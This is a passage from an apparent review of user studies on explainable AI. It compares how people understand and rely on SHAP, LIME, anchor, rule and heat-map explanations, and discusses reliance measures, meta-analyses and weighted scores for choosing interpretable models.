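*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) compared these four displays and two others. The two others are a SHAP force plot, which puts the contributions in one continuous bar, and ELI5, which lists them in a table with coloured rows. About three-quarters of the study's 818 participants were beginners in machine learning or had no knowledge of it. The comparison of the six displays involved 438 participants, with a separate group for each display, and the other 380 took part in follow-up experiments.

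The model recommended whether to grant a loan, using age, education, occupation, weekly hours and sex. It was heavily biased, approving 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. Participants saw three men, three women, and a pair who differed only in sex, one of whom got the loan. Every display used the same contributions and the same order of features, so the study compares displays rather than methods of calculating contributions.

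For each case, participants answered three comprehension questions: whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power, and which factors pushed the model towards "yes" or "no". They also answered four questions about bias, such as whether the model included potentially discriminating factors, and five about trust, such as whether they would trust it to decide on a loan for them. The table gives average total scores.

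| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People were poor judges of their own understanding. The correlation between perceived and actual comprehension was 0.33, so perceived comprehension accounts for about 11% of the variation in actual comprehension.

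People who understood the model better tended to trust it less (correlation −0.28). Kaufman and colleagues attribute this to perceived bias. In their analysis, each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust, which gives an indirect effect of −0.63. The remaining direct effect of comprehension on trust was 0.05 and not statistically significant.

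This makes sense for a model that treats women so badly, since someone who notices the problem should trust it less. But the two scales also overlap, because the bias score counts disagreement with "This model is fair", and anyone who disliked the model for another reason might have marked it down on both.

Self-interest also affected trust, which was 1.26 standard deviations higher when participants expected the model to give them a loan or thought it would be right to refuse them. A trust score is therefore a bad substitute for a test of understanding. The ceteris-paribus display produced the most trust but had the second-lowest comprehension score.

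### Whether the questions favoured contribution charts

Anchors came last, but two of the three comprehension questions were about information that an anchor doesn't show. An anchor doesn't rank the features, so readers can't use it to find the most powerful one. It also lists only the conditions that settle the outcome, so the anchor for the rejected applicant above would leave out the applicant's low debt, which counted in their favour.

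People who saw LIME charts scored 18.2 points more than people who saw anchors. The LIME group earned 7.7 of its 41.2 points on the approval question and the rest on the two questions about contributions. If the Anchors group did at least as well as guessing on the approval question, that question explains no more than about 4 points of the gap, and the questions about contributions explain at least 14.

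Missing information may not fully explain the result, because the choice of display also significantly affected answers to the approval question. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that ceteris-paribus profiles were not designed to show importance, and that other questions might better measure how well people understand them. The same is true of Anchors. A fairer test would include questions that an anchor answers directly, such as whether someone with the same missed payments, no savings and high debt would also fail. Although the low score is good evidence that people can't read contributions from an anchor, it is weak evidence that they misunderstand the rule.

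### Changing the display and changing the model

Kaufman and colleagues then ran three follow-up experiments, each comparing two versions of a survey. The table gives the differences in standard deviations.

| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding exact values to ceteris-paribus profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
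| Making the bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the first experiment, moving the mouse over a profile showed the model's output and the direction and size of each feature's effect. These were the answers to the comprehension questions, so a higher score was almost certain. The result supports the idea that ceteris-paribus profiles originally scored low because they lacked the information needed to answer the questions.

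The second experiment used a new display that combined features of the most successful displays, such as LIME's probability bar. One group saw it with the biased model and the other with a model trained to approve similar shares of men and women, and of older and younger people. The fairer model was slightly less accurate (79.0% compared with 81.4%), but people trusted it more.

In the third experiment, both groups saw the biased model. One version of the display added ceteris-paribus plots when the mouse moved over a feature, while the other was simpler and had no axes. The more complicated version led people to perceive less bias and trust the model more, with almost no difference in comprehension. A company could therefore make a discriminatory model look more trustworthy without giving any false information.

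That finding is important if it holds up, but the statistics are puzzling. Kaufman and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for all the effects on perceived bias and trust. With about 75 people in each group, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations would ordinarily give a p-value of about 0.2. The tests may have treated each person's answers as independent, as the tests in the experiments on rule length did. The comprehension gain in the first experiment and the trust gain in the second are large enough to be credible even if so, but the effects in the third may not be. The first experiment also reused the earlier results for ordinary ceteris-paribus profiles instead of recruiting both groups together.

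### Rules and weights in the same tasks

*Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared a decision tree with a table of weights on the same tasks. To use the table, readers multiply each feature value by its weight and add up the results. Both explanations were global surrogates for a small neural network, so the experiment doesn't test SHAP charts or Anchors directly. One network predicted the quality of wine and another whether mushrooms were edible, each from six features. To keep readers from relying on prior knowledge, the researchers renamed the outcomes "Type 1" and "Type 2".

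The main study had 340 participants, after the researchers excluded 300 others who failed screening questions. Each person used trees, weights or a random mixture of the two. They first predicted the network's output in 40 cases, then tried to reverse its output in another 40 by changing one feature. The explanation was visible in some trials, and participants had to remember it in others. These were the clearest differences between the two forms:

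| Task | Tree | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms: predict the output with the explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Wine: predict the output from memory | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Wine: reverse the output | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Trees worked better than feature weights on the mushroom data, but weights worked better on the wine data. The mushroom data had more non-linear relationships, which a single weight per feature can't express. In the loan example, having savings adds 40 points for people with two or more missed payments but only 10 for everyone else, so no single weight for savings can be right for both groups. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller than the wine tree, which may have helped.

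People found trees harder to remember. When the tree disappeared, accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% for mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% for wine. Hiding the weights made no significant difference.

These accuracy figures compare people's answers with the network's, but the surrogates agreed with the network on only 90% of the cases shown. Someone who applied the tree perfectly would therefore score 90%, so 78.7% should be judged against 90% rather than 100%. The mismatch matters more when people try to reverse the output. Participants in an earlier study with the same task were told to change a feature as little as possible. A reader who moves a value just past the tree's threshold has understood the tree but may not have reached the network's threshold. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that the wine tree represented the network's thresholds badly. The score of 26.8% therefore includes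 the surrogate's errors as well as readers' mistakes.

### Modelling how readers reason

In that earlier study, 24 students thought aloud while using the explanations. With weights, some did rough arithmetic, while others ignored the exact numbers and used the sign of each weight and whether the feature's value looked high or low. With trees, they followed the path from the top. To reverse a decision, they worked backwards from the total, changed a feature they remembered as influential, or moved a value across one of the tree's thresholds. Some repeated a change they had made before, whether or not it suited the new case.

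Bin Rawshan and colleagues turned these strategies into a computer model of a reader, called CoXAM. It has three main parts:

1. **Memory.** The simulated reader stores each weight, or each piece of the tree, as a separate item. Items are easier to recall if the reader has used them often and recently.
2. **Judgement.** The reader turns the evidence into an answer, with more errors when the evidence is ambiguous.
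3. **Choice of strategy.** The reader balances the chance of a correct answer against the time it takes.

For weights, the strength of the evidence is

e = |sum of the contributions| / sum of their absolute values.

If the contributions are −6, −3 and +1, e is 8/10 = 0.8, and the answer is fairly clear. If they are −5, +3 and +1, e is 1/9 = 0.11, and the reader could easily go wrong. This matches one student's comment that it was hard to decide when the total was close to zero. The value of a strategy is

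value = probability of a correct answer − γ × expected time,

where a higher γ means a more impatient reader.

The memory component may explain why trees are hard to remember. To follow a path with two questions, the simulated reader has to recall seven items: a feature, a threshold and the next branch for each question, and the final class. If each recall succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would recall the whole path only 48% of the time. A reader using weights can forget a minor weight and still get the right answer.

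CoXAM's accuracy for predicting the network's output was typically within about 2 percentage points of people's, across 12 combinations of data set, explanation and visibility. For reversing the output, the typical error was 5.5 points. But the researchers had fitted the model separately to each participant's answers, so this shows that it can reproduce the behaviour it was fitted to. Predicting how new people would use a new explanation would be a much harder test. The strategies it assigns to people are also inferred rather than observed, including the estimate that people with trees repeated an earlier change in about 43% of attempts to reverse the output.

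Bin Rawshan and colleagues say that researchers can use CoXAM to form hypotheses before a user study, but still need to test real users. CoXAM could save effort by identifying explanations that require too much memory or arithmetic.

### Inferences beyond the explanation

Someone can answer every question about what an explanation shows and still draw conclusions it doesn't support. Suppose the rejected applicant is told, "If you had savings, you would have been approved." This is true, but it doesn't follow that savings are the most important feature. Having fewer missed payments would have raised the score to 85%, compared with 75% for having savings.

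In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues tested for this kind of mistake by showing 200 people in the United Kingdom explanations of a model that predicts disease risk. For half of them the model was a decision tree, and for the other half it was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. The explanations came directly from these readable models, so any misunderstanding came from the reader, not from an unfaithful surrogate.

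Each person saw four kinds of explanation and judged two statements about each as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One statement was about something the explanation showed, and the other was about something it left out, so the correct answer to the second was "cannot infer". For instance, a bar chart of feature importance shows how much the model relies on body mass index overall, but not whether a higher index raises or lowers the predicted risk.

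| Explanation | Correct on what it shows |
|---|---|
| Plot of how two features affect the prediction | 85% |
| Bar chart of feature importance | 68% |
| Statement of what change would reverse the prediction | 53% |
| The model itself | 50% |

Participants did much worse on questions about information the explanations left out. They did best with explanations that stated what would reverse the prediction, but only 39% answered correctly. Participants chose "cannot infer" an average of 1.9 times in eight questions, although it was the right answer to four. Those who scored well on what the explanations showed were not significantly better at recognising what was missing.

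For statements about what an explanation showed, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who didn't. For statements about missing information, however, people who answered incorrectly using the importance chart or the model itself were significantly more confident than those who answered correctly.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also easier to misinterpret. The evidence for a general rule is weak, because it comes from four explanations that differ in content as well as difficulty, each tested with one statement of each type. Some people may also have avoided answering "cannot infer" because it felt like admitting defeat. Still, the results are a strong reason to include questions whose correct answer is "cannot infer". If the test had covered only what the explanations showed, the two-feature plot would have looked like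 a success, even though most people drew an unsupported conclusion from it.

Chromik and colleagues, cited by Xuan and colleagues, found that people also make the mistake of drawing conclusions about a whole model from local explanations, which explain only single predictions. A reader of the rejected applicant's LIME chart might think that savings add 40 points for every applicant, when most would gain only 10.

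### Charts explained by a language model

A written explanation could warn readers about these mistakes. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested whether text from a language model improves people's impressions of a chart. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol seven explanations as images, including SHAP and LIME charts and a heat map of a faulty circuit board, along with information about each model. The language model described each chart's purpose, how to read it and what it implied.

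In August 2026, 128 people rated all seven charts with and without the text, in random order. They rated each from 1 to 5 on whether they understood how the model worked and, separately, on whether they trusted its prediction.

| Rating | Chart alone | Chart with text |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| Perceived trust | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Both increases were statistically significant. Only 75 people passed all the attention checks, but their results were similar. An earlier version of the study, with 63 other participants and text from GPT-4o, also found increases in both ratings.

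Participants did not have to answer questions about the charts, so the study can't show whether their understanding improved. Higher ratings are poor evidence that it did, because perceived and actual comprehension were only weakly correlated in the loan study. Truss and colleagues say the results are compatible with either better understanding or an illusion of it. Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with the text, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some may have skimmed the text and felt reassured by its presence.

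The text sometimes did more than explain the chart, because Truss and colleagues had instructed the language model to include relevant improvements in accuracy. For example, the explanation of the circuit-board heat map said that such maps had helped inspectors find 93% of defects instead of 82%. This chart had the largest increase in perceived understanding, but a good track record is also a reason to trust a prediction. Removing the accuracy claims and adding questions with known answers would show how much the explanation itself contributes.

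Almost all of the increase in trust was associated with the increase in perceived understanding. In the loan study, by contrast, better understanding went with less trust, but that study measured actual comprehension of a model with an obvious fault. The text about the seven charts may have given people little reason to suspect a fault.

### Predicting a model's output from image heat maps

An image classifier has no named features like savings or debt, so explanations have to point to parts of the picture. A heat map colours each area according to how strongly it influenced the prediction. This shows where the important area is but not what matters about it. If a map highlights a wolf's head, the model could be using the ears, the eyes or the colour of the fur.

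To find out whether people learn anything from such explanations, researchers ask them to predict the model's output:

1. Participants study images together with the model's predictions and explanations.
2. They try to work out what rule the model is using.
3. They see new images and say what the model will predict.

Suppose a model labels any dog-like animal in snow a wolf. A participant who has worked this out will predict "wolf" for a husky in snow, while one who just identifies the animal will say "husky". The new images need to include such cases, because if every wolf were in snow and every husky on grass, participants could predict every label correctly without learning anything about the model. Researchers should leave explanations off the new images, since a heat map for a particular prediction can reveal it.

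Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used this kind of test with 465 people in *VisionLogic*. Their method combines heat maps with something closer to rules. It finds a small set of the network's internal features that is enough to reproduce a prediction, and turns each feature into a condition that is either on or off. It then uses a heat map to choose an area of the image, blurs that area, and checks whether the condition switches off. If it does, the area matters for that condition, which a heat map alone can't establish.

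The test covered three pairs of animals. Geng and colleagues report a "utility" score, which is a group's average accuracy divided by that of a baseline group. In such tests, the baseline group normally sees the images and predictions without explanations. The table gives results for ACE, an older method that groups similar pieces of images into visual concepts.

| Animals | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy with ACE | Utility of ACE |
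|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 68.2% | 68.7% | 1.01 |
| Otter or beaver | 89.0% | 85.5% | 0.96 |
| Kit fox or red fox | 85.7% | 80.0% | 0.93 |

For all three pairs, people predicted the model's output more accurately with VisionLogic than with ACE or CRAFT, another concept-based method, and the differences were statistically significant for the first two pairs. But ACE gave almost no advantage over the baseline for huskies and wolves, and people did worse with it on the other two pairs. Comparing VisionLogic with the baseline is therefore more informative than comparing it with ACE.

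The baseline group's accuracy for huskies and wolves also rose with practice, from 65.7% in the first session to 70.3% in the third. Without such a group, researchers could easily attribute this improvement to the explanations.

Utility scores from different pairs are hard to compare because their maximums differ. The baseline for otters and beavers is 89.0%, so perfect predictions would give a utility of only 1.12, whereas the maximum for huskies and wolves is 1.47. A score of 1.10 would be close to perfect for otters and beavers but a modest improvement for huskies and wolves.

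## Whether understanding an explanation improves decisions

Someone who can predict that a classifier will label a husky in snow a wolf understands something about the classifier, but may not identify animals any better with its help. A comprehension test can't show whether they do, because it is scored against the model's output. In a decision study, people make their own decisions with the model's advice and are scored against what really happened. A loan officer who foresees that the model will wrongly reject an applicant gets a point in a comprehension test for predicting the rejection, but in a decision study only for approving the applicant.

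Researchers then compare officers who see advice and explanations with three other results:

| Comparison | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Officers alone | whether advice and explanation together help |
| The network alone | whether the officers add anything |
| Officers with advice but no explanation | whether the explanation adds anything |

Without comparing people who see only an AI's prediction with people who also see an explanation, researchers can mistake the effect of the prediction for the effect of the explanation. Alufaisan and Marusich (2020), in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, tested people with no AI, with an AI's prediction, and with both a prediction and an explanation. Predictions tended to make people more accurate, with or without an explanation, but there was no conclusive evidence that the explanation made a meaningful difference.

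### Over-reliance, under-reliance and appropriate reliance

In many studies, people make a decision, see the advice, and can then change their decision. Suppose a loan officer follows this procedure for the lender's 100 past applications, and the network is right on 90 of them.

| First decision | Advice | Final decision | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 65 |
| wrong | right | right | 15 |
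| wrong | right | wrong | 10 |
| right | wrong | right | 2 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 4 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 4 |

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, which the officer did in 8 of the 10 cases with wrong advice (80%). Under-reliance means rejecting right advice, which the officer did in 10 of the 90 cases with right advice (11%). Reliance is appropriate when the officer accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice, which happened in 82 cases (65 + 15 + 2). When there are only two possible decisions, the rate of appropriate reliance equals the officer's accuracy, because rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one.

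These measures don't show whether the advice changed anything. In four of the eight cases of over-reliance, the officer had already made the same mistake alone. Max Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two measures in 2023 that count only cases where one party was right and the other wrong. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas, which amount to:

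relative AI reliance = own mistakes corrected after right advice / own mistakes that met right advice = 15/25 = 60%

relative self-reliance = right decisions kept despite wrong advice / right decisions that met wrong advice = 2/6 = 33%

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used this approach and ten used the older one. Some studies also report how often people agree with the advice (88% here), but that rate counts agreement with good and bad advice alike.

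The officer was right 71 times before seeing the advice and 82 times afterwards, so the advice helped. But the network alone would have been right 90 times. If A is the network's accuracy, u is under-reliance and o is over-reliance, then with two possible decisions

final accuracy = A(1 − u) + (1 − A)(1 − o).

An officer beats the network only by rejecting more wrong advice than right advice. This officer rejected two pieces of wrong advice and ten of right advice. The network made only ten mistakes, so even catching all of them would only have offset the ten pieces of right advice rejected and produced a tie.

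An explanation can help people accept an AI's correct advice but make them less likely to keep their own correct answer when the AI is wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that relative AI reliance was 0.3% to 32.9% higher when explanations included examples than when they only listed features. Relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. Both intervals are wide, so either effect could be trivial or large, but together they suggest that examples made people more willing to follow the AI, whether or not it was right.

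### A visible formula for apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated what apartments in New York City had sold for, with help from a model. The simplest version of the model used only two features:

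price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

Another version used eight features. For each version, some participants saw the formula and others saw a black box, which made four groups. A fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded prediction, with one exception described below. Any difference between the four groups therefore came from how the model was presented.

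In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned their true prices. For each of 12 new apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model predicted a price of about $1.5 million, including $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms.

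People who saw the two-feature formula were significantly better at predicting the model's output, so the short, visible model was the most interpretable by the standard of a simulation task. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box (p = 0.5). The researchers chose a sample that gave them an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference, so they could have missed a smaller effect. People with a model made smaller errors than people without one but larger errors than the model itself, so following its predictions would have made them more accurate.

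For the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the model's formula, with either two or eight features, stayed closer to its inflated prediction than people who saw a black box. This apartment was fictional, so it had no true price. The other unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real, and it was the only one for which the two-feature and eight-feature models gave different predictions. People who saw a formula estimated its price less accurately than people who saw a black box, and people with no model did better than people with one.

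A second experiment with 750 people divided prices by ten to bring them closer to the national median and had the same main results. In both, people who saw the eight-feature formula made the largest errors in predicting the model's output and in estimating ordinary prices.

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, used a measure called weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|.

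Someone who first guesses $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has a weight of advice of 0.25. Again, weight of advice did not differ significantly between the short, visible formula and the eight-feature black box. But this time people who saw a formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes. They had estimated the prices of all the apartments before seeing the model, which may have helped them notice the unusual ones.

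The fourth experiment tested that idea on 800 people by warning half of them that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who got no warning, those who saw the formula again stayed closer to the inflated predictions than those who saw a black box. The two groups did not differ significantly when they were warned. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself.

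Another explanation is that a formula makes a prediction look justified, which a warning would also counteract. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations. Either way, apparently few participants used the formula to question a price, although they could calculate prices with it and it contained what they needed to find the fault. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, and the researchers used this fact to design the unusual apartments.

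### Proxy tasks and ratings as substitutes

A team could avoid the cost of a decision study if cheaper tests predicted its result. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared a simulation task, which they call a proxy task, with a real decision about the same 24 pictures of food. The question was whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time and gave one of two explanations:

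- four pictures of similar plates whose fat content it knew
- a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 102 other people gave their own answers, and 65 of them received advice and saw both kinds of explanation in turn.

| | Similar plates | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
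| Proxy task: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Decision task: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision task: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People trusted and preferred the similar plates more in the proxy task, but the ingredients more in the decision task. Even within the decision task, these ratings did not predict which explanation would better help people catch the AI's mistakes. People accepted its mistakes 52% of the time with the ingredients, compared with 37% with the similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues think the two tasks give different results because a proxy task forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can ignore it and take the AI's advice.

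The study is stronger evidence against ratings than against proxy tasks. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the explanations in either the decision task or the proxy task, so the proxy task led to the right conclusion on that measure. However, it did not reveal the difference in over-reliance. The study also compared only two explanations, too few to show how often proxy tasks mislead.

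It did find a benefit from explanations. People were right 46% of the time on their own, 68% with the AI's advice and 74% with advice and an explanation. The difference between 68% and 74% is less certain than its p-value of 0.02 suggests, because the test appears to have treated all 2,016 answers as independent, although they came from 84 people, of whom only 19 had no explanations. The researchers repeated both experiments and report the same main results, which makes the benefit more credible. Even so, people with explanations did no better than the AI alone.

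More recent evidence also suggests that ratings are a weak substitute for measuring behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of how much they relied on an AI correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed its advice. The ratings therefore account for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice, which includes times when the advice was wrong.

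Researchers still draw conclusions about reliance from participants' ratings. *Explaining AI Without Code* (Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues, 2026) tested charts of feature effects on 20 people. It measured whether they could produce and interpret the charts, how satisfied they were and how much they trusted the system. The paper suggests that the explanations improved participants' ability to judge when to rely on the model, but participants never had to decide whether to accept a prediction, and the study had no comparison group without explanations.

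### Results from many studies

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, pooled earlier experiments and found that explanations had no effect on decisions compared with AI predictions alone. The early findings may therefore not be specific to apartments and food.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Its measure was Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

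Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, reached a slightly more favourable result. In data from 4,589 participants, explanations improved task performance slightly beyond the gains from AI advice alone. The improvement was larger in studies with a higher risk of bias, so the true benefit may be smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

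A small average gain in appropriate reliance doesn't show that people have become better at spotting the AI's mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave a single combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it broke its advice down. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and there was no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. If most advice is right, anything that makes people accept more of it will increase appropriate reliance.

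### Participants, tasks and stronger models

Defenders of explanations can object that these experiments gave explanations little chance to work, most obviously because of who took part. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. A loan officer knows more about lending than a crowdworker does, and may be able to recognise when an explanation gives a bad reason. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, but the studies they compared varied so much in other ways that this is weak evidence against the objection.

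The best evidence that explanations help experts make better decisions comes from *Knowing (Not) to Know*, which reports two experiments with domain experts. The experts made predictions, were rewarded for performance, and could delegate any task to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of how the AI generally made its predictions became better at judging their own ability, which led them to delegate more often and more effectively. The benefit came from understanding themselves better as well as understanding the AI. But the experiments differed from most others in their incentives and the option to delegate, as well as in their participants, so expertise may not explain the benefit.

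The two early studies are better criticised for making it too easy to finish the task without reading the explanation than for setting tasks that were too easy. Participants in the apartment experiments received a flat payment, however accurate they were, and Raees and Papangelis cite evidence that people over-rely less when a correct answer is worth more to them. The tasks themselves don't appear to have been too easy, since people without advice got 46% of the yes-or-no questions about food right, which is worse than guessing, and the apartment model was more accurate than its users.

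The objection about strong models has the most support. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, people and AI together outperformed both alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when it was better than them (g = −0.54). They illustrate this with a study that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
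|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own opinion. An explanation can't easily replace that skill. Someone who knows nothing about birds gains little from learning that the AI looked at the beak. This limits how far the negative results apply, but it also weakens the case for explanations, since lenders and hospitals often want a model because it is more accurate than their staff.

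### Designs that could show a benefit

An explanation can improve a decision only if it helps people separate good advice from bad. Suppose the network rejects an applicant because of two missed payments and no savings, and the officer has a letter from the bank admitting that it recorded both missed payments by mistake. Without the explanation, the officer wouldn't know whether the network had relied on those errors, which would be a good reason to overrule it. An experiment could include such letters for some applicants and test whether officers with explanations make better use of them. The explanations would have to be faithful, or officers would overrule good advice because of factors the network hadn't used.

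The experiment should also measure over-reliance separately. If an explanation reduced the officer's over-reliance from 80% to 60%, overall accuracy would rise by only two points, from 82% to 84%, because the network is wrong about only ten applicants. If judgements are independent, the experiment would need about 5,500 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in accuracy. To have the same chance of detecting the change in over-reliance, it would need about 80 judgements of wrong advice in each group, which would arise in about 800 ordinary cases. Researchers could use fewer cases by including more wrong advice, but officers might then learn to distrust a network that deserves more trust in practice.

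People may also need time to learn when an explanation signals a mistake. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice, and never told people the correct answers. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any condition. When people received explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When people received both, the combination tended to do better (g = 0.30).

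Combining explanations with feedback is promising, but its effect is not established. Only 24 results combined the two, and the 95% interval for their average runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No study varied feedback experimentally, so the studies that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways. A little feedback is not always enough. In the first apartment experiment, participants learned ten true prices, and the visible formula still didn't help them.

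Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary the opportunity to learn. For the lender, this would mean randomly assigning officers to four groups, with or without explanations and with or without feedback, and comparing their later decisions as well as their average performance. Ordinary lending provides poor feedback, since loans take years to repay and rejected applicants never receive one. Using past applications from when the lender approved everyone would avoid both problems, because the software could show officers each outcome straight after they decided. The officers would then need a final round without feedback, to check that what they had learned would still help them in their job.

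## Combining accuracy, simplicity and user results

Suppose the lender is choosing between three rule models and has tested each with its loan officers. Model A is the original loan list, and the other two are larger. The last column gives the share of simulation questions that officers answered correctly.

| Model | Accuracy | Total conditions | Officers' correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 83% | 6 | 88% |
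| B | 86% | 12 | 96% |
| C | 88% | 30 | 76% |

Model A is the simplest, C is the most accurate, and officers do best with B. B could be easier to use than A despite having more conditions if, for example, it is a tree. To choose between them, the lender can combine the measures into a weighted score, add up each model's ranks, or look for models that no other model beats on every measure.

### Weighted scores

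A weighted score needs all the measures on one scale. Min–max normalisation gives the worst model 0 and the best model 1:

scaled value = (value − worst) / (best − worst).

B's accuracy becomes (86 − 83) / (88 − 83) = 0.6. A scores 0 on accuracy, 1 on simplicity and 0.6 on officers' answers. On the same measures, B scores 0.6, 0.75 and 1, and C scores 1, 0 and 0. The lender multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results.

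| Weights (accuracy, simplicity, officers) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third each | 0.53 | **0.78** | 0.33 |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | **0.86** | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.16 | 0.66 | **0.80** |

Every model wins under one of these sets of weights, so the name of the winner means little without them.

Margot and Luta proposed a score of this kind in 2020 and used it to compare four rule-learning algorithms:

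interpretability = w₁ × predictivity + w₂ × stability + w₃ × simplicity.

Predictivity measures accuracy, stability is the Dice index, and simplicity depends on the total length of the rules. Because predictivity is part of the overall score, an algorithm can become more "interpretable" by predicting better, even if its rules are no easier to read. High marks for simplicity and stability can also make up for useless predictions. Requiring a minimum accuracy would exclude a rule like "always approve", which is as short as possible and never changes between samples.

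Weights are easier to justify when they have a practical meaning. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, search for trees with a low value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of leaves.

Here λ is the penalty added to the error for each leaf. If λ is 0.01, an extra leaf has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. The loan tree has five leaves and an error of 17%, while approving everyone takes one leaf and has an error of 20%. Lower scores are better. At λ = 0.005, the tree is better, with a score of 0.195 against 0.205 for approving everyone. At λ = 0.01, approving everyone is better, with a score of 0.21 against 0.22 for the tree. A lender may find it easier to decide whether a leaf is worth half a percentage point of accuracy than whether simplicity should make up 30% of a score.

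### Normalisation and double counting

The way the lender scales simplicity can also change which model ranks first. With weights of 20% for accuracy, 60% for simplicity and 20% for officers' answers, B beats A by 0.77 to 0.72. But if the lender scores simplicity by dividing the smallest number of conditions in any model by each model's own number, A gets 1, B gets 0.5 and C gets 0.2, and A beats B by 0.72 to 0.62.

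Min–max normalisation also makes each model's score depend on the other models in the comparison. With half the weight on accuracy and a quarter on each of the other measures, C beats A by 0.50 to 0.40. If the lender adds an "always approve" model, with 80% accuracy, no conditions and 100% correct answers from officers, the ranges widen and A beats C by 0.51 to 0.50, although neither has changed. The lender can prevent this by fixing the reference points in advance. For example, 80% accuracy could score 0, because approving everyone achieves that, and 90% could score 1, because that is the network's accuracy.

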